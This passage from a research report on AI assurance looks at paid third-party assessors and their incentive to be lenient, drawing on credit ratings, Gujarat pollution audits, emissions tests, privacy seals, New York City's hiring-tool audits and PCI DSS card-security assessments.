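#### Credit ratings

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model ratings shopping together with a rating agency's temptation to lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency shows its report to the issuer, the company selling the investment, which pays only if it wants the report published. Issuers don't pay to publish bad ratings, so an agency earns nothing when it honestly gives one.

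The agency inflates a bad rating if the fee exceeds its expected loss of reputation. That loss is the value of its reputation multiplied by the chance that the investment is bad and defaults. The fee depends partly on how many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these trusting investors include fund managers whose pay barely depends on returns and managers who must buy highly rated products because of regulation. A purchasing officer who only needs an AI certificate on file is in a similar position.

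The model predicts more rating inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely, and for issuers that bring an agency a lot of business. It also predicts, across a broad range of assumptions, that the market works less well with two agencies than with one. Two agencies could in principle give investors more information, but the issuer can publish the better rating and withhold the other.

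Bolton and colleagues assume a value for reputation in the main version of their model. They also work through a two-period version where this value comes from the agency's future profits, and the single agency does better in every case of that version. They do not work out what happens with three or more agencies.

#### When shopping does less harm

Lerner and Tirole are more optimistic in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, chooses a certifier to persuade users to adopt the technology. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give the sponsor's interests, and users know this. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement makes users more willing to adopt it or pay for it.

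*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) sets out the model in a simple form. A technology is worth a + b + c to users, where a is its known strength, b is a hidden quality that the certifier can discover, and c is any concession from the sponsor, such as cheaper licences.

Suppose that b is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10, and that the sponsor makes no concessions. If a is −2, users adopt only if b averages at least 2 among the technologies that the certifier endorses. A soft certifier can achieve this by endorsing every technology with b above −6, so the sponsor succeeds 80% of the time. If a is −6, the certifier has to reject every technology with b below 2, and the sponsor succeeds only 40% of the time. The sponsor therefore needs a strict certifier only when its proposal is weak.

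If this holds in AI, competition between assessors need not make them more lenient, because customers would give less weight to a certificate from a lenient firm. But it also implies that a developer with a good reputation can choose a lenient assessor without putting customers off. The model assumes that users know how strict each certifier is, and few customers could say whether Schellman or BSI judges AI management systems more strictly. Chiao and colleagues add that the link between friendly certifiers and small concessions weakens when there are few standards bodies to choose from.

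### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that never lies may still tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a certifier that discovers a seller's quality and decides in advance how much to publish. Under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains.

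Suppose, as an extreme case, that a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to buyers, and that a certifier charges $50 for a certificate that contains no information. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller except the very worst buys one and sells the product for $50, the average value. Buyers learn almost nothing about the products, and the certifier's fees equal the sellers' entire revenue.

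Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, explain why this result does not apply everywhere. In Lizzeri's model, certification only moves money between people, because the same trades would take place without it. The certifier must also charge the same fee whatever it finds. If it could charge more for a better certificate, and could not lie, full disclosure would earn it the most. But the rating agencies in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model can lie, and a higher fee for a better rating tempts them to do so.

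Lizzeri also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, whereas it makes matters worse in the models of Strausz and of Bolton and colleagues. The main difference is that Lizzeri's certifiers always follow the rules they announce. Competition can lead honest assessors to disclose more, but it also weakens their incentive to be honest.

In Lizzeri's model, the seller knows the quality of its product, but frontier developers often do not know what their own models can do until somebody tests them. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, separate a seller's existing private knowledge from new evidence that testing produces. They find that a monopoly certifier brings out all of the private knowledge but provides too little new evidence, even when testing costs it nothing.

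An assessor paid by its client might go easy because of how it prices its tests. Sellers with better products gain more from an informative test because they are more likely to do well in it. If the certifier offered a good test to weaker sellers at a price they would accept, stronger sellers would want it too, and the certifier would have to leave them more of the profit. It avoids this by offering less informative tests. In one worked example it provides no new evidence, although the best sellers get a perfect test when information is valuable enough. If the same holds for AI, a dominant assessor might prefer to certify a developer's account of its own safeguards and sell too few of the difficult tests that would give everyone new information.

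### Would it help if the buyer paid?

The client's fee creates the temptation to go easy, but Stahl and Strausz argue that charging the buyer instead would leave buyers knowing less. Suppose that 30% of products are good. A good product costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer, while a bad one costs nothing to make and is worth 30. Without certification, buyers who can't tell them apart would pay at most the average value of 51, so makers of good products could not cover their costs.

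If the seller pays, only makers of good products buy a certificate, for 40. Buyers then know that any product without a certificate is bad, so they learn the quality of every product, including those nobody inspected.

If the buyer pays and checks cost the certifier nothing, the certifier earns the most by charging 17.5 per check. Makers of good products ask for 65, and so do about 43% of the makers of bad ones. A product offered at 65 is therefore equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer pays for a check just over half the time. In about 14% of all cases, the buyer pays 65 for something worth 30. The certifier chooses a price that keeps buyers as uncertain as possible, because uncertain buyers pay for more checks. But it would earn more than twice as much by charging sellers, so it would choose to charge them instead.

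Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier always tells the truth. They regard capture as a primary concern but deliberately leave it out, so their result concerns how much buyers learn from honest certificates. They also find that buyer payment can do better when a subsidy brings the price of a check below its cost. Fasten and Hofmann (2010), in *Two-sided Certification*, reach a different answer on what a certifier would choose. Their certifier sells to both buyers and sellers, with the larger share going to sellers, and discloses a rating ordered by a buyer only to that buyer.

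A missing certificate is also informative only if buyers know a good seller would have bought one. A frontier AI developer may lack a certificate for its safeguards against model theft simply because it found no suitable one on sale.

### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies have long replied that leniency would be too dangerous for them because their business depends on their reputation. This argument has some merit. Andersen collapsed after Enron, and Strausz considers documented cases of capture to be relatively few. A large accounting firm or certifier that checks AI companies has much more to lose than its AI fees if a scandal would drive away its other clients, and legal liability can add to the loss. But the small number of documented cases is weak evidence of honesty, because there would also be few if outsiders rarely discovered false passes.

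Concern for its reputation will keep an assessor strict only if failures are common enough to expose false passes, outsiders can distinguish a false pass from bad luck, and relying parties then take their business elsewhere. Bolton and colleagues, comparing the rating agencies with Andersen, note that the agencies did not lose business in this way after 2008. Buyers may keep asking for a rating they no longer believe if a law or contract requires one.

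Reputation keeps an assessor honest only if the assessor also expects to earn enough from future honest work. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models whether reputation is enough to discipline rating agencies. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary of the results, an agency may build a reputation through accurate ratings and later profit from it by selling inflated ones. An agency has less incentive to tell the truth when more of its business comes from complex products.

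The value of a good reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro write in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that it depends partly on fee income, default probabilities and competition for skilled analysts. In a young AI market with scarce staff, fast-growing fees and few recorded failures, reputation probably won't work well as a check on assessors, at least for small specialist firms.

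### What a separate standard changes

When an outside body writes the standard, the assessor cannot decide what a pass means. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies the effect of this. One of its examples is ISO 9001, a quality-management standard that ISO writes and the four largest accounting firms certify against. In the paper's model, a seller that does not at first know its product's quality can pay a monopoly certifier for a test and then hide the result.

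A certifier that designs its own test makes it precise and expensive, so only some sellers buy it. Buyers then cannot tell whether a seller is hiding a bad result or never took the test. A designer who wants buyers to know as much as possible would choose a blunter test, for example one that lumps all poor results together. The certifier then charges less, more sellers take the test and fewer can hide a bad result. Asseyer and Weksler consider this consistent with the wide use of Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, which reaches 96% of the US dishwasher market. But only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, a much finer measure.

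A separate standard setter can leave the market better informed, even if the certificate is less precise. But Asseyer and Weksler assume that results are verifiable, which rules out false passes, so their model cannot show whether a separate standard setter makes assessors more honest.

The honesty condition suggests that separation has mixed effects. A published requirement raises p by giving outsiders something to compare a failure with, provided the requirement is specific enough to make a breach obvious. But when many firms can assess against the same standard, the work is divided among them, so each has less future profit to lose, and clients can shop around more easily. Separation does not change g, because the client still chooses and pays the assessor and can take next year's business elsewhere.

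## What do experiments and records show about who pays the assessor?

Economic models can show when an assessor has a reason to be lenient, but measuring how often assessors are lenient requires someone to repeat their checks and compare the results. The best evidence of this kind comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team of engineers repeated the readings at the same waste pipes and chimneys.

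### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the water and chimney gas, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The scheme's written rules included strong safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

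*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some of the readings.

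With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 factories in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rule. Roughly half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
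- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the unchanged group, whose auditors did not know that this could happen. Those auditors had reported dust in chimney gas above the legal limit in 7% of readings, but the colleges found it above the limit in 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to make a client look good would have no reason to hide a very clean chimney, so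 many auditors had probably written down a passing number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform cut these false passes by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the firms' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

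About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the unchanged group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest factories made the cuts, and many were still over the limit afterwards.

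The likely reason is that the board was far more likely to punish large violations than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the factories that were likely to be punished.

### Which part of the reform worked?

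The factories in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. In terms of the honesty condition, random assignment and pooled pay reduced the gain from pleasing the client, and repeat readings raised the chance of exposure. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would have little reason to take samples.

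The evidence on the separate effects is limited. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the unchanged group. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but something else could have caused the rise, because the bonus started for everyone in the group at once. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at factories in the unchanged group, which suggests that the risk of a re-check has some effect even when the client still pays.

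The higher fee probably did little by itself. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only 21,000. On average, an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have earned more by continuing to skip them.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who copies only part of the package. Gujarat's board approved a permanent reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. The reform combined random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research network behind the experiment, describes the new rules as part of what the researchers had tested.

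India's national government has since adopted part of this approach. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave the fee, and how it reaches the auditor, to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear which audits must be randomly assigned. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates. State pollution boards would have to act on the auditors' findings, but the article also reports that 5,671 of the boards' 11,562 posts are vacant.

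### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies used to earn their money from investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while investors paid S&P, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid it instead. A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, which the researchers measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit.

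The effect was modest. For bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Even slight leniency therefore gave borrowers a good reason to care which agency was lenient.

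However, higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that, after the same switch, the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits. The paper suggests that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. On this reading, S&P's ratings were too harsh before 1974 because it lacked that information.

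Both findings can be true, since an agency may favour its clients a little and still know much more about them. The second finding is probably the best empirical argument for letting AI developers pay their assessors. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company, and a hired assessor may see more of it than an outsider. But researchers could compare the rating agencies only because borrowers eventually default or repay. An assessor with better access to an AI company might write a better-informed verdict or just a more sympathetic one, and researchers have no similar record of outcomes to tell them which.

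More recent comparisons don't clearly favor either payment model. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compares Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Differences between agencies can evidently matter more than who pays them.

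Investors also have reasons to want generous ratings. Some face rules that make them hold more capital against risky bonds, so a bond with both a high yield and a high rating appeals to them. Fazeli (2020), in a working draft titled *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Charging the customer would not necessarily make an AI assessor strict either, since a customer who only needs a certificate on file would also prefer a pass.

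### Rival garages and emissions tests

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to private garages and other licensed sites. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the years studied, so garages can compete for customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Their main incentive is the owner's future repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a site the following year if it had failed their car.

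The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, and found that every extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led a site to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. They estimate that local competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first nearby rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

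Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. The effect of nearby garages was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. These results suggest that the effect does not arise just because cars are better maintained in neighbourhoods with many garages.

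The strongest sign of cheating is that more competition raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but its computer then shows several self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The older cars could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer ones were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Competition seems to have produced leniency mainly where the test was easy to manipulate.

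Newcomers reacted most strongly to competition. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.3 percentage points at sites in their first year, compared with 0.07 at established ones. Newcomers had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. Yet a newcomer with no rival nearby was stricter than an established site. Many AI assessors are also young firms looking for their first clients, so the number of competitors they face may matter more than their inexperience.

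Official supervision did not remove the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections, at least one at every site, and revoked 66 licences. Nobody re-tested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates. They also acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove cause and effect, because the number of rivals in a place is not random.

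### Factory audits and privacy seals

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

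The data include only the violations that auditors recorded, and no second team checked for ones they missed. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from the rest in ways the study could not measure. Still, the results suggest that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. A buyer that pays for the audit could still get a poor one if it sends the same tired, badly trained team every year.

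Privacy seals show what can happen when certification is easy to get. TRUSTe charged websites for a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified sites with others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

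Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A famous shop does not need one to reassure visitors, and if the certifier checks little, a dishonest site can get one as easily as an honest site. The seal did not quite cover spam and unwanted software, because a site can follow its published privacy policy and still distribute them. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been safer avoiding the sites that displayed it.

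In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Customers could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had checked the site that year.

### How far the results apply to AI

The settings differ in how easily an outsider could discover that an assessor was wrong, and the studies differ in how well they can separate cause from coincidence.

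| Setting | What could expose a wrong verdict | How the study isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | A second reading at the same outlet, usually within weeks | Random choice of factories |
| Bond ratings | A default, perhaps years later | One agency changed its payer while another stayed the same |
| Emissions tests | A second test of the car, which nobody made | Comparison of sites and cars with more or less reason to cheat |
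| Factory audits | A second visit, which nobody made | Statistical adjustment for differences between audits |
| Privacy seals | Tests for spam and unwanted software | None; it compares certified and uncertified sites |

The Gujarat findings should carry over best to tests of how a model behaves. If an assessor reports that a model refuses 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, a second team can check the figure by sending the same requests, provided it gets the same version of the model with the same safeguards. It is harder to check a judgement that a company's risk committee is independent enough, because two careful assessors could disagree about it.

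The New York method would not work for assessments of frontier developers. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to detect a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a lenient assessor's pass rate would look much like a strict one's. To detect leniency, someone would have to re-check individual verdicts.

Violations were also common in these older settings. In the unchanged group in Gujarat, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over a legal limit, so even a small number of repeat readings would have exposed the false reports. Catastrophic AI failures are much rarer, so a re-check would have to look for weak safeguards, which may be common enough to find, instead of waiting for accidents.

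### New York City's audits of hiring tools

One mandatory scheme of paid AI audits already has a public record. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

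The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios" by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for published audits and found 18, along with 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others could decide that the law did not apply to them, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules read this narrowly. An employer that treats the score as one minor factor among several can conclude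 that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gave the score.

The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the auditors were honest. Deciding that they did not need an auditor was cheaper for employers than looking for a lenient one. Frontier developers could similarly avoid assessment under any scheme that lets them decide which models or uses it covers.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain about ranking software if they don't know it was used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools in the first two years of enforcement. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found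 at least 17 potential cases.

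## What happened when payment card security was split this way?

Employers in New York City could often decide for themselves that the audit law did not cover them. Businesses that accept payment cards have much less choice, because banks require them by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of safeguards for card numbers and other account data. Since the first version came out in 2004, several companies have passed an assessment and then lost tens of millions of card numbers.

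Five card brands (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. Anyone can download the text for free. The council does not enforce the standard. The brands impose it on banks called acquirers, and each acquirer imposes it on the businesses whose card payments it handles. If criminals steal card data from one of those businesses, the brands can bill the acquirer for the losses, and the acquirer then tries to recover the money from the business.

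Businesses that handle more than 1 million card transactions a year must have an audit, according to the FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency. A business that needs an outside assessment chooses and pays a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), a firm on the council's approved list.

### How an assessment works

The business and its assessor first agree on the scope, meaning the people and systems that handle card data or could affect its security. A shop can shrink the scope by separating its tills from the rest of its network. This makes the assessment cheaper and improves security, but a mistake in setting the scope can leave a route to the card data that nobody checks.

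The standard has 12 main requirements, ranging from firewalls and encryption to regular security tests and written policies. The assessor reads policies and network diagrams, interviews staff, and collects screenshots, configuration files and test results. If a chain has hundreds of shops, the assessor checks a sample of sites and devices. The assessor then fills in the council's template for a Report on Compliance, which goes to the acquirer or the card brands.

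A company that has a genuine technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written may use a "compensating control", a substitute safeguard. For example, a shop whose old tills cannot handle strong passwords might cut the tills off from other systems and monitor every login. The assessor has to judge whether the substitute is good enough, which leaves more room for leniency than a yes-or-no check. According to the *2024 Payment Security Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company that is itself a large assessor, about a quarter of companies used at least one compensating control in 2023.

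The company repeats the assessment every year, sometimes against new requirements. Version 4.0 of the standard, published in March 2022, introduced 64 new requirements (Bloomfield, 2025, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*). Companies could treat 51 of them as optional until 31 March 2025. Three years' notice gives companies more time to prepare than AIUC-1's quarterly revisions do, but it also gives attackers three years to exploit a weakness the council has already identified.

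### How the council supervises assessors

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) sets the conditions for joining the list. A firm needs insurance and at least one year of security auditing experience or three separate audits. It pays the council a fee for each region where it works, plus annual fees for requalification and staff training. Each fully qualified assessor on its staff must hold one professional certificate in security and another in auditing, and pass the council's exams.

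Assessors may sell security products to the companies they assess. They may not assess a company they control or have invested in, and they may not offer or accept gifts to win work. An assessor must disclose in its report whether the client uses the assessor's products or any system the assessor set up or manages. If it recommends its own product as a fix, it must also mention alternatives. It must also keep the staff who do assessments free of conflicts of interest. A firm can therefore run a client's firewall and also report that the firewall meets the standard, if it discloses the connection and separates the staff. Italy's accreditation body is stricter with ISO certifiers and bars them from selling management-system consultancy.

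An assessor that also sells products to the shop it assesses has more to lose by upsetting the shop. The assessor discloses these sales in its report, which goes to the acquirer or the card brands. They may or may not act on the disclosure, and the shop's customers never see the report.

The council can audit an assessor at any time, and the assessor pays for any site visits. The council notifies the firm, asks for redacted reports, working papers and the internal quality manual, and checks whether the firm documented its procedures and followed them. Bob Russo, then the council's general manager, told SC Magazine that reviewers examine the evidence to make sure assessors "are not rubber-stamping" their clients (*PCI Council revokes company's QSA status*). Assessors must keep that evidence for at least three years.

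Such a review can expose an assessor that copied another firm's report or has nothing on file. It is less likely to expose one that collected tidy evidence about the wrong systems, because the procedure does not include retesting the client's network. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges retested the same chimneys. The council also considers complaints from clients, who have little reason to complain about an undeserved pass, and from the card brands, whose complaints are probably more useful.

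An assessor whose work falls short can enter "remediation", a paid programme of improvement. Its name turns red on the public list, but it can normally go on assessing. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* gives poor documentation, weak internal quality control and lapsed insurance as possible reasons. It also expresses "full confidence" in every assessor on the list, including those in red. The red listing would probably deter careful merchants but might not deter those looking for an easy pass.

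The council removes firms that refuse remediation, and may remove those that fail it. In August 2011 it removed the assessor CSO, which had not corrected its shortcomings to the council's satisfaction, according to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation*. SC Magazine reports that other firms had gone through remediation or left the programme voluntarily. Under the 2021 rules, a firm removed for poor quality cannot reapply for two years. A firm that specialises in payment cards would lose its whole business, so the threat is serious if the council is likely to notice poor work.

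### Three companies that had passed

#### CardSystems

CardSystems processed card payments for Merrick Bank, an acquirer with about 125,000 merchants. In January 2004, before PCI DSS existed, Merrick refused to let CardSystems start work until it had passed Visa's security programme, and CardSystems hired the technology company Savvis to get it certified. In June Savvis reported that CardSystems had sufficient safeguards and recommended that Visa recognise it as fully compliant. Visa did so, and Merrick let CardSystems begin.

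In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick that hackers had broken in. The breach exposed as many as 40 million card numbers. *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, sets out the bank's allegations. Investigators found that CardSystems had stored unencrypted card data on its servers for more than five years, so the fault already existed when Savvis issued its report. Merrick also said that Cable & Wireless, which carried out the early part of the assessment, spent three days on site in 2003, though the bank later said it was only one. According to Merrick, nobody from Savvis visited in 2004.

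If these allegations are true, the assessor missed something a competent check should have found. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) reports that the bank paid the card brands $16 million, which went to the banks that had issued the stolen cards. CardSystems agreed to settle FTC charges that it had failed to protect consumers' data, according to Finextra's *Savvis faces bank lawsuit over CardSystems data breach*.

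Merrick sued Savvis for negligence. Savvis replied that it had written the report only for CardSystems to submit to Visa, and had stamped every page as confidential and not for redistribution. In January 2010 the court let the suit go ahead, because Merrick had plausibly claimed to belong to a limited group of banks whose decisions Savvis meant to influence. The order did not decide whether Savvis had done its work badly. The court had already dismissed claims against Savvis by an insurer of credit unions that issued cards, because the credit unions were no different from anyone else in the Visa and Mastercard systems.

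This distinction matters for any scheme in which the public is a relying party. Under the Arizona law the court applied, an assessor owes a duty only to people it intends to inform, or to a limited group it knows will receive its findings. The court rejected the credit unions' claim even though they had a closer connection to Savvis's report than a member of the public would have to an AI developer's certificate.

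#### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems, another processor, passed an assessment by Trustwave in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that criminals had been collecting card numbers from its network, and US prosecutors later put the total at about 130 million. The attackers got in through a weakness in a web form and eventually reached the payment systems, where they copied unencrypted card data as it crossed Heartland's internal network.

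PCI DSS requires encryption when card data travels over open, public networks such as the internet, but it did not require Heartland to encrypt data inside its own network. Other requirements should have kept the attackers out, but the lack of internal encryption was a gap in the standard, so even a stricter assessor could not have failed Heartland for it.

Heartland agreed to pay the card brands about $100 million. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, called the audits worthless, though he had an interest in shifting the blame. In 2018, ten years after the assessment, two of Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued the assessor, Trustwave, to recover the $30 million they had paid out. Beazley is now the insurer behind AIUC's policies.

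#### Target

The American retailer Target was certified compliant in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. About two months later, attackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network. They installed software on the tills that copied card data from memory, and they took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security systems raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time.

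Two banks sued Trustwave and Target in March 2014, alleging that Trustwave had failed to find the weaknesses. Trustwave replied that it had not monitored Target's network. Both banks dropped their suits within weeks, so no court examined the quality of the assessment. The case against the assessor also looks weaker here than at CardSystems, because an assessor can check in September that a company has an alarm and a procedure for responding to it, but cannot know whether anyone will follow that procedure in December.

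### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon's data show how quickly safeguards lapse after a company passes its assessment. Verizon's assessors often do an interim check several months before the yearly assessment. Nearly all the companies in the data had passed before, and the standard requires them to keep every applicable control in place all year.

| Year | Companies with every control in place at the interim check | Average share of controls not in place |
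|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only one company in seven was fully compliant, but the average company had more than 95% of its controls in place. Full compliance is rare when the list of requirements is long. If a company has 250 controls and each independently has a 99% chance of being in place on a given day, all of them will be in place on only about 8% of days. The weakest area was regular testing of systems and networks, where fewer than half of the companies met every requirement in 2023. Gaps there are worrying because companies rely on those tests to find their other weaknesses.

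Verizon partly attributes the fall in 2023 to the extra work of moving to version 4.0. Chance may also have played a part, because the samples appear to have been small. In 2018 the company was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. But the main percentages for 2023 all fit a sample of 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant, and those for 2022 fit a sample of 34. Verizon also sells advice on staying compliant, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to lapses. Still, the share of its clients that stayed compliant was never much more than half, and it used to be lower. Digital Transactions reports that 92.5% failed the interim check in Verizon's 2013 report, 88.9% in the 2014 report and 80% in the 2015 report.

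Verizon has described a pass as proof only that a company could demonstrate compliance when it was assessed, for the sample the assessor checked. A bank that relies on a ten-month-old report is trusting the company to have stayed compliant since.

### Was any breached company compliant?

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors after the breach. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said in March 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. Defenders of the standard have often repeated this claim.

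The claim may well be true, but it is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems. Suppose compliance gave no protection, so that criminals broke into compliant and non-compliant companies at the same rate. With the 2023 figures, six out of seven breached companies would still be non-compliant, and the chance that ten in a row would all be non-compliant is about 21%. If half of all companies were compliant, as in 2015, that chance would be only 0.1%, and ten in a row would be strong evidence that compliance helps.

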